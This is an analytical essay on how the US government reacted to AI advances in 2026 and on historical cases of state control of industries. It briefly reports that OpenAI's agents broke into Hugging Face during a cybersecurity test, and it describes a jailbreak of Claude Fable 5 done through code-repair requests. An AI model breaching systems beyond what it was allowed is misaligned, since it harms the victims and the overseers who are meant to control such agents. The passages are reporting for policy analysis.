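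Its advantages depend on having several decision-makers. Belfield argues that a US president would find it harder to use AI for a surprise attack or a power grab if allies and companies had to know about the work. But he also expects the US government to make the final decisions and only consult its partners, because voting could cause gridlock. That makes the arrangement a much weaker check than the table implies. He answers that allies could leave, and that some of them have things the United States needs, including the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that produce advanced chips. He concedes that allies in East Asia also depend on American military protection, which would make leaving difficult.

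Allied staff could also be spies. Klaus Fuchs, who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, had British citizenship. Belfield would keep the computers in the United States under American security, and he points out that Americans spied for the Soviets too. But tight security would subject researchers to intrusive vetting, travel restrictions and windowless offices, and some would refuse to work under those conditions.

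His argument about cost has weakened since 2024, when he expected clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars to strain even the largest companies and push governments to pool their money. By 2026 the companies were spending on that scale. The case for the partnership now rests on legitimacy and safety alone, which are less persuasive to governments that would have to share control.

### A public developer that competes

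*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes that the US government build its own data centers, train its own models on them, organize public data and hire the necessary experts. Existing companies would stay in private hands but face rules like those for public utilities. For example, the law might prevent one company from owning chipmakers, cloud services and model developers together, or require cloud companies to treat all customers equally. This plan does not fit on the ladder of state involvement because the state would control its own developer and only regulate the others.

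Sitaraman and Pascal expect a public developer to make the government less dependent on companies whose leaders may disagree with it. Its staff could also judge private products better and negotiate lower prices. Sitaraman and Pascal consider the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers computing power, too small and too reliant on private providers. In a separate paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Joel Dodge argues that the government could create a public cloud under the Defense Production Act, the same law that Ackerman wants to use for confiscation.

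In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) draws on his work in the AI infrastructure business and, before that, on government supercomputing. He rejects the idea that the government could hire "more affordable mission-driven staff", because AI experts can earn far more elsewhere. He argues that applications for public services would be cheap, but the data centers and models behind them would be enormously expensive and would duplicate work that companies already do. He prefers partnerships like the ones the Energy Department uses to buy its supercomputers. He also doubts that a public developer would be free of conflicts of interest, given how campaign money works in American politics.

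These are mostly factual objections, and spending since 2024 has strengthened the one about cost. But Lockwood was too confident on another point. Sitaraman and Pascal warned that a contractor might withhold important products because its leaders disagreed with government policy, and Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever done so. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to drop its limits on military use comes close to an example. Whether the government should be able to avoid such limits by building its own model is a question of values, and some people will see the company's refusal as a useful check on the government.

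Schneier and his co-author offer a better reply on cost. They argue that a public model can set a baseline that companies have to match on qualities such as transparency, even if it doesn't beat the best private models. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built on public supercomputers with appropriately licensed data. Apertus cannot seriously compete with OpenAI and Anthropic on performance, but they say it is far more transparent and complies better with EU rules.

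Some calls for public AI involve less public control than this. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* describes case studies from nine countries, whose programs range from outsourced provision and "state-corporate fusion" to public options. In Italy, the Five Star Movement has called for state-run AI to protect public institutions from Big Tech. Il Foglio points out that this confuses state ownership with Italian control of data, which private Italian or European companies could also provide.

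How much a public developer could achieve would depend on how far it lagged behind private companies. Sitaraman and Pascal note that private firms have put far less effort into improving veterans' benefits than into choosing which advertisements people see. A model two years out of date might still help improve those benefits. It would be much less useful for safety research, their other purpose, because officials could not use it to learn what the newest private models can do.

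## What the US government did after the capability jumps of 2026

Forecasts of a government takeover and plans for public ownership both depend on officials acting when AI models suddenly improve. Between April and early December 2026, US officials learned of a model that could find long-hidden flaws in software, a way around another model's safeguards, a break-in by AI agents, a claimed proof of a famous mathematical conjecture, and weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. They acted on some of these within days but seem to have done nothing about the proof.

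### Why sudden events sometimes change policy

Political scientists have long asked why governments ignore a problem for years and then act on it within weeks. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent "streams": the problems officials notice, the solutions specialists have worked out, and the political mood. A major change becomes likely when the three come together during a "policy window." A crisis can open this window, and so can an election that brings in new people. Somebody also has to be ready to connect the streams, such as a senator who already has a draft bill.

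Policy windows usually close quickly. Officials take a small step and feel they have dealt with the problem, or they fail to agree and lose the will to try again. Sometimes the public loses interest, or specialists have nothing workable to offer. Kingdon also found that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It usually has to confirm a worry officials already had or follow similar events.

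Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or shows that greater harm could follow, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at about the same time, so the people who normally dominate a policy area cannot prepare their version of the story first. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued over oil pollution for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the spill.

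Birkland also found that organized specialists affect how Congress responds to disasters. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers pressed Congress for better prevention. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief payments.

Aschenbrenner expects official concern to build up with each leap in AI. Kingdon and Birkland instead give reasons to expect governments to act in bursts after events that look harmful, then lose interest unless somebody has a solution ready. On their theory, a large advance that harms nobody should produce little response. The theory is easy to fit to almost any outcome afterwards, so the dates of government actions and the policy instruments used are a better guide than whether a policy window seems to have opened.

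### Mythos and the order that the White House withdrew

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, and the model's ability to find security flaws made it the best-known example of a new kind of danger. In May the government reached voluntary testing agreements with AI developers.

According to the law firm Steptoe, a draft executive order reportedly would have required a 90-day review of new models before release. The White House abruptly withdrew the draft before the planned signing, after industry leaders raised concerns. Steptoe dates the cancelled signing to early May, while other accounts put it on May 21. The order that Trump signed on June 2, 56 days after the Mythos announcement, made the review voluntary and cut it to 30 days.

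Steptoe attributes the June order in large part to models that could find serious software flaws, many of them unnoticed for years. Much of the order is about cyber defense. It gave the Pentagon and several civilian agencies 30 days to protect their networks against AI-driven attacks. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to set up a clearinghouse for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Other officials had 60 days to develop a testing process and decide which models it would cover. Steptoe suggests companies that take part might face less scrutiny from regulators or sell to the government faster.

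Mythos supports the first two links of the claim fairly well, since outsiders learned of an advance and the government responded in eight weeks. But the final order was much weaker than the draft, even though Mythos had not become any less capable. The jump can explain why Trump signed an order on AI security, but not why the review was voluntary.

### Two restrictions in June

Ten days after the order, the government took a much harsher step. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received the directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had launched on June 9. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's response. Willison, a software developer, ran a script that tried Fable 5 about once a minute, and he lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five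 hours after the directive arrived.

Anthropic said that officials had cited national security without giving details. It understood the reason to be a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent) that involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

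Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. But if its account is accurate, the directive was not a reaction to a new ability, because GPT-5.5 had the same ability and stayed on the market. Officials may instead have worried about what else Fable 5 could do once someone got past its safeguards. If so, the minor vulnerabilities were only evidence that the safeguards could fail, and the model's overall capability prompted the directive. The government has not published enough to show which explanation is right. It lifted the directive on June 30, after 18 days.

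While the directive was still in force, the government dealt with OpenAI's next model more gently. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

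The request became public on June 25. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued the directive against Anthropic, had discussed GPT-5.6 with Sam Altman the day before. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Altman told employees that this was not how OpenAI preferred to release models in the long term, and said he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The limits ended on July 9.

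OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but a government request is harder to refuse 13 days after the Commerce Department has caused a competitor to shut down two models. Both restrictions lasted less than three weeks, but they were the closest the government came to soft nationalization in response to a capability in 2026, because officials influenced who could use a finished product.

Kingdon's account helps explain why the government used an export-control directive. When officials heard about the jailbreak, agencies had not yet designed the testing process that Trump had ordered, but officials could issue the directive the same day. It was a poor fit, and the government dropped it after finding another way forward with the companies. The June events led to no lasting restriction on either company.

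### The breach, the accord and the task forces

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The Federal Trade Commission and Senator Josh Hawley opened inquiries that covered AI companies' conduct. But the breach may not have prompted the commission's inquiry. Axios reported in September that the inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach.

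Of the events of 2026, the breach comes closest to Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it was sudden, had an identifiable victim and showed that worse could happen. The main White House response came on September 29, when Trump signed a safety accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. It had not done so by early December.

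Five days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton and named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes Trump's description of its purpose, which begins with ensuring that America continues to lead the world in AI. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating American AI companies.

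The Force began work in mid-October with 120 days to produce its report (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so the deadline is around mid-February 2027. The Force also told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". Clayton's formal duties include developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Such a plan could lead to binding rules, but the reporting deadline also gives officials a reason to wait.

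The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of October 13 and announced it on November 5. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's functions, including coordinating criminal and civil cases, recommending enforcement priorities and writing guidance on prosecutions. The task force mainly targets foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful conduct. It therefore focuses mostly on the misuse of AI and less on the companies that develop it.

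The memorandum also allows the task force to require notice before prosecutors open an AI investigation or bring charges. This could help prosecutors work together, or help senior officials stop a case against a favored company. The task force absorbs a unit that the department created in January to challenge state AI laws, and one of its jobs is to advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation". It is probably not entirely a reaction to the summer's events, since part of it existed before Mythos.

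### A proof, a broken cipher and a set of deadlines

On November 20, Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, announced his claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* places the announcement one day after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, called the announcement historic but said real understanding would take a long time.

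In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari and Senator Sanders responded to the claim and to Alexandr Wang's warning by calling for a pause. Sanders also wanted a moratorium on data centers. Common Dreams reports that he and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also create a Cabinet-level agency for AI. In Kingdon's terms, the bill was a solution waiting for a policy window. The White House and the federal agencies are not known to have taken any action over the proof.

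The government did act when similar mathematical skill turned out to threaten encryption. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on standards for post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Outside experts considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the government disclosed that AI companies had also found weaknesses in cryptography that people use today. The same day, the NSA issued guidance telling operators of classified and military systems to find and remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved, and to move faster to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

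The NSA called the discoveries, along with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, but a separate statement from the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office played down the immediate danger. Both can be true, because spies can store encrypted data now and read it once they have the means. But Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the severity, while cryptocurrencies fell sharply and the shares of cybersecurity companies rose. The White House and the companies then issued coordinated statements on Saturday, December 5.

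Outsiders cannot tell how quickly officials responded, because Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI date the discoveries only to "recent months". Officials may have known for weeks or longer before December 2, in which case the episode would not meet Birkland's condition that officials and the public learn at about the same time.

Officials also had a solution ready in post-quantum cryptography. In June, Trump had signed Executive Order 14412, which set deadlines for moving government systems to it. Agencies had until 2030 and 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. The December announcement sped up this policy. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), officials promised in the joint statement to work more closely with banks, energy companies and other critical industries but set no new dates.

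Users of encryption have to do nearly all of this work. The AI companies agreed to restrict access to their findings and to strengthen safeguards against models helping with new attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. The government announced no limits on the models that made the discoveries.

On December 3, during the encryption scare, Trump's task force met the six companies to set dates for the September accord. The internal teams and outside auditors are due by December 31. CNA also lists minimum standards for internal controls and a meeting of an independent committee of each company's board, both due by January 31, 2027. The controls are supposed to monitor whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways, which is close to what happened to Hugging Face.

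The companies will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which relays a Semafor report, adds that officials and companies had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. The commitments have no legal force, but they have deadlines, so outsiders will be able to see by February whether the companies have met at least some of them.

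The table sets out the year's main responses. Days run from the time the public learned of the trigger.

| Trigger | Response | Days | Binding on AI companies? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 7 | Testing agreements, May | 24 to 54 | Voluntary to enter | No known reversal |
| Mythos Preview | Draft order with a 90-day review | 44, if withdrawn on May 21 | Reportedly would have been | Withdrawn before signing |
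| Mythos Preview | June 2 order with a 30-day review | 56 | No | In force |
| Reported jailbreak of Fable 5, launched June 9 | Export-control directive, June 12 | 3 after launch | Yes | Lifted after 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, before release | Request to limit access, June 25 | Before launch | No | Ended after 14 days |
| Hugging Face breach, July | Inquiries by the trade commission and a senator | Unclear | No order so far | No known outcome |
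| Breach and other summer incidents | Accord, September 29 | About 75 | No | In force |
| Same incidents and the accord | Super Intelligence Force, October 4 | About 80 | No | Report due around February |
| No single event | Justice Department task force, October 13 | None to count | No | In operation |
| Riemann claim, November 20 | None known by December 5 | None | None | None |
| Encryption weaknesses | NSA guidance, December 2 | Officials knew first | No | In force |
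| September accord | Dated commitments, December 3 | 65 | No | Due by January 31 |

Only the June 12 directive legally bound an AI company. It was also the quickest response whose timing is publicly known, and it ended sooner than any of the voluntary measures except the limits on GPT-5.6. The slower responses have lasted longer, perhaps because they are less demanding for the companies.

### What officials reacted to

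Most of the responses in the table concern computer security. Officials responded to models that could find flaws in software, a jailbreak that exposed such flaws, agents that broke into a company, and weaknesses in encryption. They said little about advances that did not obviously help anyone attack a computer system.

Two results from September show the difference. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard testing conditions, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best score when the puzzles came out in March was about 0.5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score on the original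 version in July 2025 was about 5%. The two mathematics scores are hard to compare exactly because the problems changed, but the improvement was clearly very large.

By most measures these jumps were larger than the one that led to the June directive, and they were public. No federal agency is known to have issued an order, opened an inquiry or called a meeting because of either. The Riemann claim drew much more public attention than a benchmark, but the executive branch does not appear to have acted on that either. The discovery of weaknesses in encryption came from the same general kind of ability, but it led to official guidance within hours of the public announcement. In their joint statement, the agencies said they were concerned about what AI's "problem-solving capabilities" mean for digital security.

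Institutions are part of the explanation. The NSA and CISA have staff and legal duties to protect networks, and they work with companies that know how to fix them. Like Birkland's earthquake engineers, these specialists can turn an alarming event into a list of tasks. No agency is responsible for responding when a model becomes good at abstract reasoning, and it isn't obvious what such an agency would order.

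The benchmarks may still have influenced officials. Trump's June order set up classified testing of new models, so the government may have reacted to Astra in private. The accord also came less than a month after the two results, and a general sense that models were improving fast may have made executives and officials readier to sign. Neither effect would leave much public evidence.

Officials also sometimes respond to a trend instead of a single event. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in a joint statement, signed by NSA officials among others, that AI would transform both attack and defense. CyberScoop reports that the agencies expected hacking abilities like those of Fable 5 to become widely available within the year. The warning was still about hacking, and the agencies called on industry leaders to improve their defenses.

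The first link of the claim therefore needs narrowing. Officials appear to respond to a jump when someone can explain it as a security threat, not just because people outside the company can see it. This matters for the forecasts of Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, who worry most about models that speed up AI research. Such a model might look more like the September benchmarks than like Mythos until it helped produce something dangerous.

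### Politics, lobbying and the elections

The most obvious alternative explanation for the June 12 directive is hostility between the administration and Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon in court. The minor vulnerabilities in the demonstration, the lack of written details and the inclusion of Anthropic's own foreign employees all fit this explanation. So does the government's decision to leave GPT-5.5 alone, if Anthropic is right about what that model could do.

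The limits on GPT-5.6 are good evidence that hostility toward Anthropic doesn't fully explain the government's action against it. OpenAI had a Pentagon contract and was on much better terms with the administration, yet the government restricted its model too. The government used different methods with the two companies, but there are reasons for that besides hostility. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials heard about the jailbreak, whereas GPT-5.6 had not been released, so they could ask OpenAI to delay it. OpenAI had also been discussing the release with the government since before the action against Anthropic. Most likely, concern about cyberattacks led the government to restrict both companies, and its bad relationship with Anthropic made officials more willing to act harshly, though this is a judgment about motives based on a few weeks of events.

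The evidence for lobbying is stronger, at least for the June 2 order. Industry leaders objected to a draft, the White House withdrew it, and the final version gave them much of what they wanted. Mythos was the same model the whole time, so it cannot explain the change. Axios attributes the delay to political infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the testing should be. That is compatible with lobbying, since companies can work through allies inside the government, but industry pressure may not have been the only cause. Either way, the capability jump brought AI security to the president's attention, and other people influenced what he signed.

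The same may be true of the accord. The companies that signed it are the ones that would have to obey a law, their own industry group coordinates the details, and they have some say over what their controls cover. But lobbying is a poor explanation for why the government acted at all, because most of the companies would presumably have preferred to release their models without a month of testing.

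The midterm elections of November 3 could explain the timing of the autumn measures. Trump signed the accord 35 days before the vote and announced the Force 30 days before it. Voters were worried about AI, and both announcements let him look active while demanding little of the companies. The real deadlines all fall after the election. But votes were probably not the only motive, because officials met the companies a month after the election and set dates when they could have let the accord fade. They might have wanted to keep the new Congress, with what Sanders calls "the new Democratic majority," from writing a law. The elections also don't easily explain the June measures, which came five months before the vote.

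The election may matter more as an opportunity for new policy, which Kingdon calls a policy window, than as an explanation of what the government did. New members of Congress can put a subject on the agenda without a crisis, and Sanders and Casar already have a bill. If an incident happened early in 2027, the new Congress would be more interested in AI rules than the one that did nothing after Hugging Face. Any bill would still go to a president who has opposed binding regulation.

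Whether the accord has a lasting effect will depend partly on how officials use it. On December 5, Clayton reminded the companies of their commitments under the accord, according to Caputo and colleagues. An agreement that nobody can enforce in court may still become the standard by which officials judge a company. It may equally be a small step that leaves everyone feeling the problem is under control.

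### Evidence that would settle the matter

Documents would help most in explaining the June directive. If the government's own tests showed that GPT-5.5 found the same flaws just as easily, and officials knew this when they singled out Anthropic, politics would be the better explanation. Security would be the better explanation if the tests showed that Fable 5 could do far more damage without its safeguards. Anthropic's account alone is not enough to settle this. The text of the withdrawn order and the comments companies and officials made on it would show how much of the change came from industry and how much from disagreement inside the White House.

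Future cases could be just as informative. If researchers found an equally serious jailbreak in a model from a company close to the administration, a comparable order would support the security explanation. If officials instead called the company privately, that would support the political one. The comparison would be closer if the model were already on sale, as Fable 5 was.

Testing the broader claim requires a large advance with no obvious link to hacking, weapons or an incident. The Riemann proof is one test, although 15 days is a short time and mathematicians had not finished judging the work. A model that publicly doubled the pace of AI research would be a better test. If the government then took control of releases or training, Aschenbrenner's view that capability itself alarms officials would look much stronger. If it did nothing until someone misused the model, officials would be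 responding to harm, and incidents would be more useful than benchmark scores for predicting a takeover.

The 120-day report will help show whether the window of 2026 has closed. If the Force proposes a binding reporting rule or mandatory testing, and the government adopts it while the companies still object, that would show that a series of incidents can produce lasting control. A report that recommends more voluntary commitments would fit Kingdon's pattern, in which officials take a small step and move on unless a new event interrupts them.

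## Cases in which the US government took control of a technology or industry

The US government did not take over any AI company in 2026, but earlier administrations went much further with other industries. During the First World War, the government ran the railroads, the telephones and the radio stations. It later built a nuclear industry and kept it publicly owned, created a public power company in the Tennessee Valley, and took majority stakes in a failing insurer and a bankrupt carmaker. People who expect a takeover of AI usually cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, but some less famous cases resemble AI more closely.

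### The Manhattan Project

The discovery behind the project was public. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon realized that this might make a bomb possible, though few other people did. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one, and Roosevelt set up a small advisory committee. The full effort began only after a secret British report of 1941 concluded that a bomb was feasible. It was already under way when physicists in Chicago achieved the first nuclear chain reaction in December 1942.

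Roosevelt therefore acted on what experts told him privately about a weapon that did not yet exist. Most Americans heard of the project only after the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* describes their astonishment that the government had secretly built something on the scale of the car industry. The case supports Aschenbrenner's view that officials will act on scientists' warnings, but it is not evidence that a public demonstration leads to a takeover, because the bombs were developed in secret.

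The Manhattan Project grew very quickly once the government committed to it. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took his figures from a once-secret personnel report. The project was mostly an idea on paper in late 1942, and it had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944. By August 1945 it had employed roughly 485,000 people in total, because even in wartime workers kept leaving and had to be replaced. At the Hanford construction site in Washington State, a fifth of the workers left in an average month, and about three resigned for every one dismissed.

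Scientists were a small part of the Manhattan Project's workforce. Los Alamos, where they designed the bombs, and its related sites never had more than a couple of thousand people. Most of the money also went to factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project's cost at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Of this, 63% went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where several plants enriched uranium, 21% to Hanford, which made plutonium, and 4% to Los Alamos. The Department of Energy gives a total of $2.2 billion by the end of the war, but monthly accounts that a reader quotes in a comment on Wellerstein's post reach that sum only in December 1946.

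The government paid for these plants because no company had built anything like them, and it hired private companies to do the work. DuPont, for example, built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) therefore describes the project as a new government program rather than a takeover of an existing company.

In AI, by contrast, private companies already own the data centers, models and customer relationships. Wellerstein puts the Manhattan Project's cost at around $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Five technology companies expected to spend $700 billion or more in 2026 alone, which is well over ten times as much even after inflation. A government AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would therefore be small beside the industry it was supposed to lead. To lead the field, the government would have to run a much larger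 program or seize existing companies, for which the Manhattan Project is a poor precedent.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

When the war ended, the government owned nearly the whole atomic industry and had to decide who should run it. Some people wanted the Army to stay in charge, while others thought military control went against American traditions. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the debate as sometimes bitter. The supporters of civilian control won, and President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over at the start of 1947.

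The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of all fissionable material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and of every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. Private companies needed the commission's permission to make atomic weapons and a license to use atomic energy commercially. The Act canceled patents that were useful only for producing fissionable material or making weapons, and it promised just compensation to anyone who lost a patent or material. The maximum penalty for passing secret data with intent to injure the United States was death.

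Private contractors could still run the Atomic Energy Commission's plants if they accepted inspections and security rules. The FBI had to investigate anyone who would see secret data. The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He also had to approve weapons production at least once a year. After the war, civilians who answered to the president and Congress controlled atomic energy, but secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge their decisions.

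Congress loosened the government's nuclear monopoly in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies own reactors under license and see some of the secret data. The government owned the nuclear fuel until 1964 and has kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and made a separate agency responsible for regulating nuclear power.

Opponents of nationalizing AI treat the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning. OODA Loop summarizes an opinion article which argues that nuclear power could have become almost free if the commission had not put weapons ahead of electricity. The commission's priorities are unsurprising for the early Cold War. The claim about almost free power is speculation, and private companies did not come close to achieving it after 1954.

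A similar law for AI might make the weights of the most dangerous models government property, let the present companies run them as contractors, exempt small research projects and license everyone else. But Congress could pass the 1946 Act cheaply because the government had already paid for the plants. With AI, the government would have to pay for models that private investors financed, or defend a refusal to pay in court. Ownership would also give the government less control, because model weights are easy to copy, whereas enriched uranium is scarce and takes an enormous plant to make.

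### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

The railroads are a better example of the government taking over a large private industry. Years of bad management and tight limits on what they could charge had left them in poor shape when the United States entered the First World War, and freight bound for the Atlantic ports then brought the network close to collapse. Congress had foreseen the problem in 1916 and authorized the president to take over transport systems in wartime. President Wilson used this power on December 26, 1917, in a proclamation that took effect two days later. He put his son-in-law, Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, in charge of the new Railroad Administration. The system had 360,000 miles of track and more than two million workers, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*.

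The railroads' owners kept their property and received a guaranteed income. The Federal Control Act of March 1918 (U.S. Congress, 1918) let the president promise each railroad a yearly payment of up to its average annual operating income for the three years ending in June 1917. The government would keep any surplus, cover any shortfall and return the property in about the same condition. Congress initially provided $500 million. A railroad that rejected the offer could accept up to 90% of the estimated sum, take its claim to a board of three referees and then go to court for the rest.

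The government used its control to coordinate rail traffic and equipment across the country. It built more than 100,000 freight and passenger cars to standard designs and invested about $1 billion, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. McAdoo also raised wages and extended the eight-hour day to all rail workers, because a strike could have hurt the war effort. He increased rates by 28% to help pay for this, but the system still lost a great deal of money. The losses are weak evidence of bad management, since the government had chosen both to improve pay and hours to avoid a strike and to guarantee the owners' income.

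The railroads and the unions were in no hurry for federal control to end. *The Wires Go to War*, a history by Janson and Yoo (2013) mainly about the telephones, explains that the Railroad Administration had been more generous with rates than the peacetime regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. The shippers, who paid those rates, wanted the old system back. The Senate passed a bill to merge the whole industry into one company and outlaw strikes, but it met opposition in the House. Wilson then announced that he would end control on March 1, 1920, and Congress passed a compromise shortly before that date.

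The compromise returned the railroads to private operation but did not fully restore the old system. Regulators could now set minimum as well as maximum rates, companies could pool traffic with official approval, and the most profitable lines had to subsidize the weaker ones. The government also guaranteed the railroads' profits for another six months. Martorelli (2024) calls the 26 months of federal control "reasonably successful" but controversial, and notes that the government did not repeat it in the Second World War, apart from seizing the railroads for about three weeks during a labor dispute. That war also led President Roosevelt to seize meatpacking and petroleum plants, often because of strikes.

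### The telephones and the radio stations

The telephone system was working well when the government took it over in 1918. The official reasons were that spies might intercept messages and that telegraph workers were threatening to strike. But Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had wanted public ownership of the telephone and telegraph networks since 1913. According to Janson and Yoo, the idea had failed in peacetime for decades. By 1914 members of Congress had introduced more than seventy bills for a government telegraph, and committees had supported the idea sixteen times, but none of the bills had become law.

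During the war the government went from proposal to takeover in only 34 days. A member of the House introduced the proposal on June 27, 1918. The only witnesses at the House hearing were three officials who favored permanent government ownership. Wilson endorsed the proposal and promised to use the power only if there was a telegraph strike, and the House approved it 222 to 4. He signed it on July 16 and ordered the takeover six days later, effective July 31, although no strike had happened. The episode closely fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, because officials already had a solution and the war gave them a chance to use it.

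The takeover was gentle on AT&T, which dominated the industry. Burleson told its managers to carry on as before and later gave daily control to a board made up entirely of industry executives. The government guaranteed AT&T's dividend of $8 a share, paid its taxes and accepted the risk of losses. Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, had worried that he would be unable to raise capital. Newcomb Carlton, the head of Western Union, told him, "It's your salvation," because the government could raise telephone rates and find him money.

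Burleson approved installation charges that AT&T had long wanted, a 20% increase in long-distance rates and higher local rates, totaling about $50 million. State regulators sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the increases by 8 to 1. Congress had authorized the telephone takeover, unlike President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills, which the Court struck down. Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* reports that consumer prices rose by 17% a year between mid-1917 and mid-1919, or about 37% over the two years, so the long-distance increase was smaller than general inflation. Customers were still angry because supporters of public ownership had promised lower rates. Even with the increases, the Treasury had to pay the telephone and telegraph companies more than $13 million for losses.

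By the middle of 1919 the takeover had little support. The war was over, consumers and state regulators resented the rates, and telephone operators in New England had gone on strike against the government, which now ran the system. AT&T also wanted its property back. Its vice president testified that the company had to raise money constantly, because each new telephone took about $150 of investment and it had installed 168,000 in three months, which comes to about $25 million. Burleson wanted to keep control, but Congress refused, and the government returned the wires on July 31, 1919.

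Janson and Yoo conclude that governments struggle to run industries that need heavy investment and whose technology is changing quickly. Both are extremely true of AI, so the telephone takeover is probably the most useful precedent for judging how well a government would run AI companies. But the telephone companies' own executives did most of the managing, and government control lasted only a year, during a period of high inflation. The case is better evidence that such a takeover soon becomes unpopular than that it has to fail.

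The takeover also left AT&T stronger. In 1913 the company had settled an antitrust case by promising to stop buying direct competitors. Burleson thought competition between telephone companies was wasteful. He ordered them to plan mergers and approved 34. Janson and Yoo credit him, more than Vail, with the return of a telephone monopoly. A government that pushed AI companies to pool their models in a crisis could likewise leave behind a private monopoly.

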